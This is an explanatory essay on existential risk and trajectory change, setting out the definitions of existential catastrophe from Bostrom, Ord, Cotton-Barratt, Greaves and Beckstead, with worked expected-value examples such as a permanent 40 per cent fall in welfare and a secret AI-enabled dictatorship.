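# Existential risk, trajectory change and the quality of the long-term future

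## Background: how long the future lasts and how good it is

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had. The clearest example is extinction, which here means the premature end of intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth, not just of *Homo sapiens*. Much of the writing on how to help people in the distant future focuses on preventing such events, because so many people could live if humanity avoids them.

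But even if humanity survives, the quality of its future could vary enormously. Humanity could last a billion years under a tyranny that nobody can remove, in comfort but without much of what matters, or in a state far better than anyone alive can imagine. A trajectory is the course of the future over time, and a trajectory change is a lasting change in that course. Philosophers disagree about which bad trajectories count, like extinction, as existential catastrophes. They also disagree about whether the concept of existential catastrophe, which centers on endings and ruin, helps anyone choose between futures in which humanity survives.

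### Value, time and probability

An axiology is a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering. Other people would also count knowledge, art, equality or unspoilt nature. An axiology only ranks outcomes, so it leaves open whether some acts are forbidden even when they would lead to the best one.

Most writers on the long-term future also hold that people matter equally whenever they live. In *The Further Future*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1983) imagined leaving a man-trap on his land which, ten years later, maims a five-year-old child. The child did not yet exist when he left the trap, but he is still to blame. Economists routinely discount later benefits, and for money they have good reasons, since money can earn interest and richer people get less out of each dollar. In *Shaping humanity's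 longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts those reasons but refuses to discount welfare itself merely because it comes later. Discounting welfare at 1 per cent a year would make a death a thousand years from now count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a death today.

Nobody knows which future will come, so people usually compare actions by their expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a future worth 10 units and a 20 per cent chance of dying out soon, which is worth nothing. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 units. An action can raise it by making humanity more likely to reach that future or by making that future better.

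### Duration, population and welfare

Ord draws the future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, running from now to the end of humanity at a date τ, and the height of the curve, v(t), is the value humanity produces at each moment, in units per year. The total value of the future is the area underneath:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average value per year. Either factor could be enormous. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and a typical species lasts roughly a million years. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and descendants who settled around younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a trillion. A million-year future whose average year was as good as one today would be worth 10,000 times as much as the present century. If its average year were ten times as good, it would be worth 100,000 times as much as the present century.

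For anyone who measures value by total welfare, average value per year splits once more:

V = n̄ × w̄ × τ

The new terms are n̄, the average number of people alive, and w̄, the average welfare of a person in a year (averaged over every year of every life, so more crowded periods count for more). Population, welfare and duration multiply one another. Ord does not assume that extra people make the world better, because there is much disagreement about how far they do. The quality of the future, meaning how good it is if humanity survives rather than how long it lasts, corresponds to v̄. Besides quality of life, it therefore includes justice or knowledge for those who value them in their own right, and the number of people for those who think numbers matter.

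### Why survival came first

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest step between peace and the 99 per cent war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth has a billion habitable years left. If the survivors' descendants rebuild after the 99 per cent war, almost all of history still lies ahead.

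A classical utilitarian would agree with Parfit because of the total happiness lost. Parfit saw that people who care little about such totals could also agree if they value science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these areas would come in later centuries. Both arguments depend on civilisation recovering after the 99 per cent war. If it stayed wretched for its remaining billion years, the gap between the two wars would narrow and might disappear.

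McMahan (1986) based an argument about nuclear deterrence on the assumption that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. Counting minds simulated on computers, Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

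Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Raising the chance of settling the supercluster by one percentage point is worth one per cent of the value of settling it, and one per cent of even a single billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He later offered a similar rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Use of the phrase "astronomical waste" has shifted since 2003. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers use it less for the value lost through delay than for the value lost by never expanding,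 or by expanding badly.

Bostrom assumed little about future lives except that they would be worth living. He thought this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide that minimum. How far above the minimum people lived could be hugely important without affecting his comparison of speed and safety, because average welfare multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from failure equally.

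The large numbers also assume that humanity, if it survives its present dangers, will probably last a very long time. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* drops this assumption and supposes instead that every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Adding up the value of each century, weighted by the chance that humanity survives through it, gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like ours. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, whatever the level of r. To reach astronomical values, one has to assume that risk is high now and will soon fall very low, which Thorstad considers poorly supported. A short expected future reduces the value of permanent improvements in quality as well as the value of survival,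 because fewer centuries would benefit from either.

### A future 30 per cent better

Two hypothetical futures each last a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time, but in one every moment is 30 per cent better, perhaps because people are healthier and treat each other more fairly. If a year of life in the worse future is worth one unit, that future is worth 10¹⁶ units and the better one 1.3 × 10¹⁶. The difference equals another 300,000 years of the worse future, about as long as our species has existed, yet people living in the worse future might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

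In expected value, a difference like this can matter as much as survival. In the earlier example, an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 10 units has an expected value of 8. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise that to 10. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the surviving future 30 per cent better would raise it to 0.8 × 13, or 10.4. The break-even point is a 25 per cent improvement, which MacAskill (2025) calculates from the same odds in *Introducing Better Futures*, though he grants that progress on quality is probably harder to achieve.

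Percentages of this kind need a scale with a meaningful zero, which is why it makes no sense to call one day 30 per cent warmer than another in degrees Celsius. The usual convention assigns zero to immediate, painless extinction. On Ord's curve, this is the case where τ = 0 and the area under the curve is zero. Extinction by plague has a value below zero because it includes the agony of the dying, while a painless extinction after a million good years has a value far above zero.

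Once the zero point is fixed, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. A superb future is more than twice as good as a decent one if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the superb future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the decent one. By that standard, "30 per cent better" is a strong claim, because it implies that one should accept an extinction risk of up to about 23 per cent to swap the worse future for the better (1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77). Anyone who finds that trade unreasonable has a reason to doubt that the better future is 30 per cent better in this sense.

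### Is extinction bad?

If extinction is given the value zero, it is bad when the future it replaces would have had a value above zero, and people with different axiologies disagree about when that is so. On the total view, which adds up everybody's welfare, extinction is a loss whenever the good in later lives would outweigh the bad. On the average view, the number of people doesn't matter in itself, and if the average runs over everyone who ever lives, extinction is a loss only if later people would have been better off than the average so far. (This version doesn't fit Ord's curve, because the contribution of one century depends on how people fare in all the others.) People with person-affecting views deny that bringing someone into existence benefits that person, so for them extinction is bad for those it kills and no loss to those who never live. Bostrom estimated that, on this view,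 extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster similar in scale to poverty and disease, unless some of them might live long enough to benefit from space settlement. On suffering-focused views, preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness. The strictest holders of these views, negative utilitarians, count only suffering and would prefer painless extinction to any future that contains suffering.

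People also disagree about the facts. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and others who would count our treatment of animals heavily against us. Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, in the final section of the last book published in his lifetime.

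These disputes do less to weaken the case for improving the quality of the future. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (Beckstead 2014) rebuilds Bostrom's argument without the premise that extra people make the world better. It starts from Parfit's case of a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved. Provided their lives are worth living, depletion has made nobody worse off. Almost everyone still thinks the community should have conserved, and Beckstead treats that judgment as one a person-affecting theory must accommodate.

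Beckstead then asked how the importance of conserving grows with the number of people it affects. If a hundred times as many people would live in the depleted world, conserving seems a hundred times as important. He called this the Principle of Scale. If the expected number of future people is astronomical and some of our actions could improve their lives, the principle implies that those actions are overwhelmingly important, even if they add no one to the population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) similarly suggests that, with estimates of 10³² future lives, or 10⁵² if one counts simulations, tiny changes in average welfare could outweigh anything we do for the near future, as could tiny changes in population or in the chance that these people ever exist.

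Beckstead acknowledged that he had no argument that the Principle of Scale holds for vast numbers, but he saw no good reason for it to fail. He also listed the assumption that we can affect so many lives among his "most questionable steps". One reader replied that many axiologies reject the principle, and that whatever justifies it in everyday cases might not extend to cosmic ones. That objection seems fair, and it applies equally to the usual case for preventing extinction. Another reader, Brian Tomasik, pointed out that the revised argument should appeal even to negative utilitarians, who see no value in creating happy people but have strong reason to care how future people's lives go.

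The 30 per cent example depends on the improvement lasting for "every moment". If the healthier, fairer society would have arrived a century later anyway, bringing it forward gains a hundred years of improvement instead of a million. A difference can last through lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) applies the term to distributions of power, values or institutions that become effectively permanent. A world government that nobody can reform or overthrow would be an example. Extinction is permanent too, but Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) treats it separately from the choice among lasting states in which humanity survives. Those states need not be bad. Ord thinks that if humanity's guiding values will become fixed at some date, whoever improves them beforehand may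 improve every century that follows.

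## What counts as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives

A world government that nobody can reform or overthrow might not shorten humanity's survival. Most writers on existential risk still want to call its rise an existential catastrophe, and they have proposed several definitions that allow this. The definitions mostly match on the worst tyrannies but differ on milder cases, in which humanity survives but life stays worse than it might have been.

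### Extinction alone

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even this definition needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only a premature end can count as a catastrophe. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a new species just as intelligent and sentient, that need not be a loss. If our descendants left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well elsewhere, their absence from Earth would not matter. But a flourishing alien civilisation in another galaxy would not make our own end less of a catastrophe. These points lead Greaves to the broader definition of extinction given earlier. She adds that our successors might not even need to be sentient, because machines without feelings could replace humanity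 and then create huge numbers of other beings with good lives.

The repaired definition still misdates some catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime whose surveillance makes rebellion impossible. After thousands of years, ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades, and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the worst of the damage came when the regime took power, because after that something was bound to destroy humanity eventually.

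Other catastrophes would not bring humanity to an early end. Greaves mentions a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Both would greatly reduce total welfare. Anyone who fears extinction because of the future it would destroy has much the same reason to fear these outcomes, so a concept meant to guide that concern should include them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would use the term "extinction risk" when a speaker means only extinction.

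### Permanent and drastic destruction

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". He grades risks by scope and severity. To be existential, a harm must affect all or almost all future generations and be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Harm that is significant but does not completely ruin people's lives is "endurable", even if it never stops.

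Bostrom then uses the concept of technological maturity to divide existential risks into four classes. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

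In permanent stagnation, civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off far below technological maturity, or rise and collapse repeatedly until humanity dies out. None of these descriptions refers to how well people live. If humanity stopped developing technology at roughly today's level and lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years, that would still be permanent stagnation and, on this scheme, an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classes it this way because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which humanity would forgo. Somebody who sees no loss in people never coming into existence could reasonably think that nothing terrible had happened. Bostrom accepts in general that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, though he expects that it usually would be.

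Flawed realisation, by contrast, depends on a judgement of value. "Dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right later. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have replaced us but are not conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Others are closer to ordinary ideas of a disappointing future, such as a vast number of minds "far less happy than they could have been", or a vast number of very happy minds in a world that lacks some other ingredient of a very valuable future. A mature civilisation might also begin well but be bound to degenerate, for instance because it splits into factions that can never reunite, or because rival colonisers use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

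Because people disagree about values, they will disagree about which futures are dismally flawed. Bostrom thinks some cases are beyond dispute, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. For the others, he treats moral uncertainty as itself a source of risk. Even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, and everyone agreed on the wish, humanity might still choose a future that seemed best but turned out to be dismal.

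### The destruction of potential

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortens the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction needs no separate mention because it destroys that potential. If humanity survives, the catastrophe can be an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but in a terrible form "with little or no value".

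Ord counts humanity's potential as destroyed even if some minor kinds of flourishing are still possible or there is still a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this explanation and proposes including it in the definition itself, by referring to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

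On this view, an existential catastrophe may not seem catastrophic when it happens. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, locking in the present state of the world would count as one. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the decision may have catastrophic effects on the rest of her life. People might even want the future that ruins humanity's prospects. For example, they might build a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice, or replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines cannot feel.

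In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether the rise of a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to say no, since we should try to avoid such a regime for the same reasons that we try to avoid extinction. But if we say yes and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent, which the definition requires it to be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential is a matter of degree, and redefined existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". On this definition, the regime's rise is an existential catastrophe because it sharply reduces the expected value of the future, even if humanity later escapes.

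### Actual losses and expected losses

Greaves asks whether the definition needs expected value. We could instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes humanity to lose a large fraction of the value of its future. She measures that value as the difference between how well things will go and how well they would go if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. This excludes value that would exist either way, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

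If an existential catastrophe is defined by actual losses, nobody can be certain at the time that one has occurred. After a global takeover that looks permanent, the regime might still fall, in which case the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Even so, preventing such takeovers reduces existential risk if they would probably last.

The definition has odder consequences for small acts. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay changes whom the stranger meets and which children they have, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent tyranny. Your help caused humanity to lose most of the value of its future, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but not obviously harmful. Refusing to help might just as easily have led to a tyranny, so nobody has a reason to spend resources on preventing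 such help.

One way to avoid the strange result is to consider only the harm that an event contains. The Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because the deaths it caused were part of the event itself, whereas the tyranny is not part of the walk across the road. Unfortunately, the same restriction would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because nearly all the value lost through extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the centuries that follow. A more promising requirement is that the event should lead to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. Greaves thinks that anyone who goes this far might as well define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, and she turns that idea into an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

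E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

E is the expected value of the future before we suppose that C happens. E(C) is the expected value on the supposition that C happens, and E(X) is the expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The right-hand bracket is therefore everything humanity stands to lose, and α is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to count. If immediate, painless extinction is the zero point, E(X) is zero and the condition becomes

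E(C) < (1 − α) × E

Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. With α at 90 per cent, an event counts only if it leaves less than a tenth of the expected value, compared with less than half at 50 per cent. She doesn't see the somewhat arbitrary choice of number as a fault, because the concept of existential catastrophe is just as vague.

The inequality works only if humanity's expected future is better than extinction. If it is worse, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that changed nothing would satisfy the condition. Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad and says that people who disagree need a different benchmark. For example, someone who thinks humanity does more harm than good because of how it treats animals might set α as a fraction of the value of human lives alone. Such people can still use the concept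 of existential catastrophe, because they can consider a permanent global tyranny appalling even if they think extinction would be harmless.

### Evidence of a catastrophe

To apply the inequality, we have to know what it means to suppose that C happens. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possible future, whether or not anybody judges it correctly. People's actual probabilities can mislead, since a bad day might make someone irrationally gloomy about humanity's prospects without being a catastrophe for anyone else. We also can't rely on observing how people's probabilities change after C, because extinction would leave nobody whose probabilities could change. Greaves therefore considers two ways of supposing that an event happens.

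The more familiar way is conditioning, in which we discard every possible future where C does not happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. We reason this way when we learn something. If a barometer falls, we raise the probability of a storm, because barometers fall before storms more often than at other times.

Greaves illustrates the problem with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took power. If the public later discovers the truth, that is terrible news but not a second catastrophe.

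Conditioning gives a different answer. Suppose that a future in which the resistance wins is worth 1 and a future of permanent dictatorship is worth 0.05. Before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 30 per cent probability that the regime is permanent, so the expected value of the future is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.715. Suppose also that people would almost never discover the new evidence unless the regime were permanent. Conditioning on the discovery then leaves almost only futures of permanent dictatorship, and the expected value falls to about 0.05. That is a loss of 93 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even when α is 90 per cent.

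Counterfactual imaging avoids this. We take each possible state of the world as it is, ask what would follow if C happened there, and move that state's probability to the futures that would result, instead of discarding the futures in which C does not happen. For example, to image on the barometer falling, we picture somebody tampering with the needle, which makes the storm no more likely than before.

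In Secret lock-in, there is a 70 per cent probability that the regime can be overthrown. If people in that situation came across evidence that the regime was permanent, the evidence would be misleading, and they could still overthrow it. The other 30 per cent of the probability belongs to situations in which the regime is permanent whether or not anyone finds out. The expected value therefore stays at 0.715 and the discovery costs nothing. (If the news made the resistance give up, imaging would register that loss, because the discovery would have caused it.)

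The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An extremely reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box and leave a smaller, visible sum. Leaving the smaller sum is excellent evidence that the box is full, but it doesn't cause the box to be full. People who think you should take both are, in effect, evaluating your options by imaging instead of conditioning.

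Imaging handles the discovery well, but its result for the takeover depends on how we describe the takeover. Suppose that the future was worth 1 before the dictators took power, and that the evidence then supported a 30 per cent probability that a takeover would be permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers the expected value to 0.715, a loss of less than 30 per cent. Imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 0.05. At either of the values that Greaves suggests for α, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only under the second description. This seems tolerable, since a takeover that might well fail is less alarming than one that will not, but it means that whether an event meets the definition depends on how we describe it.

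Definitions that use evidential probabilities also misclassify catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone had known it since, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover. Supposing that it happened would not change any probabilities, so judged on that evidence it would not count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging a past event by the evidence available just before it occurred. She also notes that philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how facts that scientists already knew can support a theory, and she expects a good answer to that puzzle to work here too.

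Objective chances would avoid both difficulties, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had these in mind when they wrote their definition. The objective chance that the secret dictatorship would last was close to 1 from the start, whatever the public believed, so the catastrophe was the takeover rather than its discovery. But it is hard to say what these chances are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that will happen has a probability of 1 at every moment, and no event ever changes it. Greaves therefore considers the chances that appear in broader descriptions of the world. John F. Kennedy meant a chance of this kind when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". However, chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which of them should supply the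 chances. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, but grants that others could reasonably choose differently.

### What "potential" could mean

Both Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential and don't mention expected value. Whether this differs from a definition based on expected value depends on what potential is. Ord deliberately leaves this open, but he discusses some possibilities in a note, and Greaves examines them.

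We could define humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. This fits the way people talk about wasted talent or missed opportunities, but taken literally it would mean that humanity's potential never falls, because even after extinction a freak fluctuation of particles could conceivably put every human being back together. We could set such possibilities aside as too unlikely to matter, but then we would be using probabilities to define potential.

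A less fanciful case causes the same problem. In Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch, which Greaves adapts from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second regime, a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it. Suppose again that the future is worth 0.05 if the dictatorship lasts and 1 if it falls. After the takeover, the expected value is

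0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0495 + 0.01 = 0.0595

If humanity was sure of a future worth 1 before the takeover, the takeover has reduced the expected value of its future by about 94 per cent. That is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. But the best possible future is still worth 1, so if potential means the best possible future, the takeover has not destroyed any potential.

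No real civilisation is certain to reach its best future, and a takeover destroys a smaller share of humanity's expected value when that value was already lower. If it was 0.5 before the takeover, the same dictatorship destroys about 88 per cent of it. The takeover is then a catastrophe with α at 50 per cent but falls just short with α at 90 per cent, which would require an expected value above 0.595 beforehand. Any one event is therefore less likely to qualify if the world is already dangerous.

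Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the escape hatch later closes, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of its remaining expected value. With the numbers above, however, the expected value would fall only from 0.0595 to 0.05, a loss of 16 per cent, because most of the remaining value lies in the lives that people lead under the dictatorship. Closing the hatch would remove more than half of the remaining value only if a future under the regime were worth almost nothing, less than about 0.01. If people do escape, the expected value rises about seventeenfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a reversal a "eucatastrophe".

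Another suggestion is that potential means the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This definition allows for bad luck, such as an asteroid that nobody could have stopped. But it would exclude many of the cases that people worry about most, which are terrible because humanity will not follow the best course. For example, a permanent dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential in this sense if the dictators could hand power back, since the best course would include their doing so. A definition of catastrophe has to take into account that the dictators will not do this.

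Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. Definitions based on either are therefore equivalent, and she thinks "expected value" is the clearer term. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value. She measures the share against immediate, painless extinction, bases the probabilities on the evidence, and uses counterfactual imaging to work out what the event destroys. She requires the loss to be permanent to keep the definition focused on realistic cases, but still regards a version based on actual losses as a reasonable alternative.

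### Welfare 40 per cent lower for ever

Dictatorships and collapses are easy cases for most of these definitions, because so little of value is left. A loss of quality alone is harder to classify. Suppose an event makes every future person's welfare 40 per cent lower than it would have been, but lives are still well worth living, and humanity lasts just as long with the same population at every date. If value is measured by total welfare, the future has lost 40 per cent of its value, because total welfare is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare.

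This is an enormous loss, as bad as losing the last 400,000 years of a million-year future with a constant population. But on Bostrom's scale of severity the harm looks endurable rather than crushing, since people's lives are far from ruined. If humanity was otherwise heading for the best feasible future, the loss is not a flawed realisation either, because 60 per cent of the achievable value is not a small part of it. It also fails Ord's test, because much more than "very little" remains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition might count it, because they never say how large a "large fraction" has to be.

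The inequality gives a definite answer once someone chooses α. The event counts only if α is below 40 per cent, and both values Greaves suggests are higher. The table compares this case with deeper cuts in welfare, assuming that humanity would otherwise have been sure of the best feasible future.

| Definition | Welfare 40% lower | Welfare 60% lower | Welfare 95% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction alone | No | No | No |
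| Bostrom: permanent and drastic destruction of potential | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Ord: very little potential remains | No | No | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: large fraction of expected value lost | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Greaves, α = 90% | No | No | Yes |
| Greaves, α = 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same inequality, α = 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers change if humanity was not heading for the best feasible future. Suppose it was heading irreversibly for a future worth only 10 per cent of the best, and a 40 per cent fall in welfare reduced that to 6 per cent. Bostrom's definition compares a future with what humanity could have achieved. Both futures are small parts of that, so both are flawed realisations, and the fall does not change the classification. The expected-value definition compares a future with what humanity could expect, and the event still destroys 40 per cent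 of that, as before.

The fraction of value lost also depends on how good people's lives would otherwise have been. Losing 4 units of average welfare a year is a 40 per cent loss if the average would have been 10 units, but an 80 per cent loss if it would have been 5. When α is 50 per cent, only the second loss counts as an existential catastrophe. People who value things other than welfare will get different fractions. Someone who thinks that half the value of the future lies in knowledge and art, and that the event leaves these untouched, would put the first loss at 20 per cent.

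In the million-year future, extinction after 600,000 years would also destroy 40 per cent of the total value, but the extinction-only definition would count it as an existential catastrophe because it is premature by 400,000 years. Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends on the date of evaluation. Judged from today, extinction in 600,000 years destroys 40 per cent of the expected value, which is too little to qualify at either of the suggested thresholds. By the day before it happens, it threatens all the remaining value and qualifies at any threshold. A permanent 40 per cent fall in welfare, by contrast, still threatens only 40 per cent of the value to come on the day before it begins.

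The classification affects what followers of Maxipok should do, because the rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Bostrom defines this as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so a future with welfare 40 per cent lower for ever is an OK outcome. Maxipok then gives no reason to prevent the fall unless doing so also makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Bostrom offers the rule only as an aid to setting priorities, and he writes in the same paper that persistent inefficiencies add up to very large losses over an astronomically long future. Forethought objects that many actions could change the long-term future substantially without affecting existential risk, so following Maxipok could lead to worse decisions. Convergence Analysis would call a lasting loss that leaves much of humanity's potential intact a "non-existential" trajectory change, and adds that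 the label does not mean the loss is unimportant.

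## Trajectory change: its definition, its kinds and how to measure them

A permanent 40 per cent fall in welfare would change the course of the future for the worse, but it is not an existential catastrophe on most of these definitions. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls changes of this kind trajectory changes. He defines the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggests picturing it as a set of graphs over time, which might show wealth, happiness, scientific progress and how well things are going overall. He admits that "a probability distribution over possible trajectories" would be more accurate, since history may not be deterministic, but he does not think the longer phrase is worth the trouble.

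### Going faster and going somewhere else

If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child can see, the parents have more free time and the school spends less on special help. Beckstead calls fairly short-run, fairly predictable effects like these proximate benefits. The child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, whose work helps other people, who help others in turn. These further effects might make the country's economy grow very slightly faster or bring some invention forward. He calls this speeding up development, because the world follows the same path more quickly.

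A trajectory change alters the graphs themselves. One of Beckstead's examples of a small trajectory change is the destruction of a species of dolphin that people really loved. The dolphins would be gone no matter how fast the world developed afterwards. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, describes the distinction as one between where we are going and how quickly we get there.

Beckstead relates trajectory change to path dependence, a concept from the social sciences. An aspect of the world is path dependent if it could easily have been different, but past events made it the way it is and changing it is now hard or impossible. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout happened to be convenient for making typewriters, many people learned it, and it is useful for everyone to use the same one. Politics may contain many such cases, since small events can set a government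 on a course that is almost impossible to reverse. For a trajectory change, though, Beckstead wants effects that last much longer than a keyboard layout.

Beckstead also looks for effects that would not have come about anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison's work mostly brought proximate benefits and sped up development. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press. He counts the death of Jesus and the letters of Paul as trajectory changes, because a dominant world religion did not have to contain exactly the moral teachings of Christianity. The US Constitution is another of his examples, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and its legal standing now makes it difficult to amend.

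These examples are better evidence of contingency than of permanence. The Constitution is less than 250 years old, and two thousand years of Christianity would be 0.2 per cent of a million-year future. Ord suggests calling a temporary change "lasting" if its effects persist for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he concedes that any cut-off is arbitrary. In a million-year future that would be 100,000 years, many times longer than any institution has existed. Nobody can yet say whether the effects of Beckstead's historical cases will last that long. He suggests that a flaw might survive for so long because later generations may have different values and see no problem, or because the arrangement may be too entrenched to be worth replacing.

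### Whether catastrophes count

Beckstead uses "trajectory change" inclusively. He writes that if we ever prevent an existential catastrophe, that will be an extreme example of a trajectory change. *Speeding up development*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his categories in the same way. In the exclusive sense, a trajectory change is a lasting change that is neither an existential catastrophe nor the prevention of one. Convergence Analysis writes "non-existential trajectory change", and needs the adjective only because it uses "trajectory change" inclusively.

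The choice of definition greatly affects what claims about priority mean. Beckstead concludes that people who want to improve the far future should above all bring about good trajectory changes and prevent bad ones. Someone who thinks that only existential risk matters can accept this on the inclusive use, because averting any catastrophe counts as a positive trajectory change. On the exclusive use, it would mean that improving the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe matters more than avoiding catastrophe. Beckstead did not claim that, and thought it unclear which of the two was the better target.

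Bostrom noticed that the inclusive claim rules out little. In an email included in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013), he remarks that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct. Weakened far enough, the principle becomes "do what is best", which is true but gives no guidance. Bostrom also pointed out that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes.

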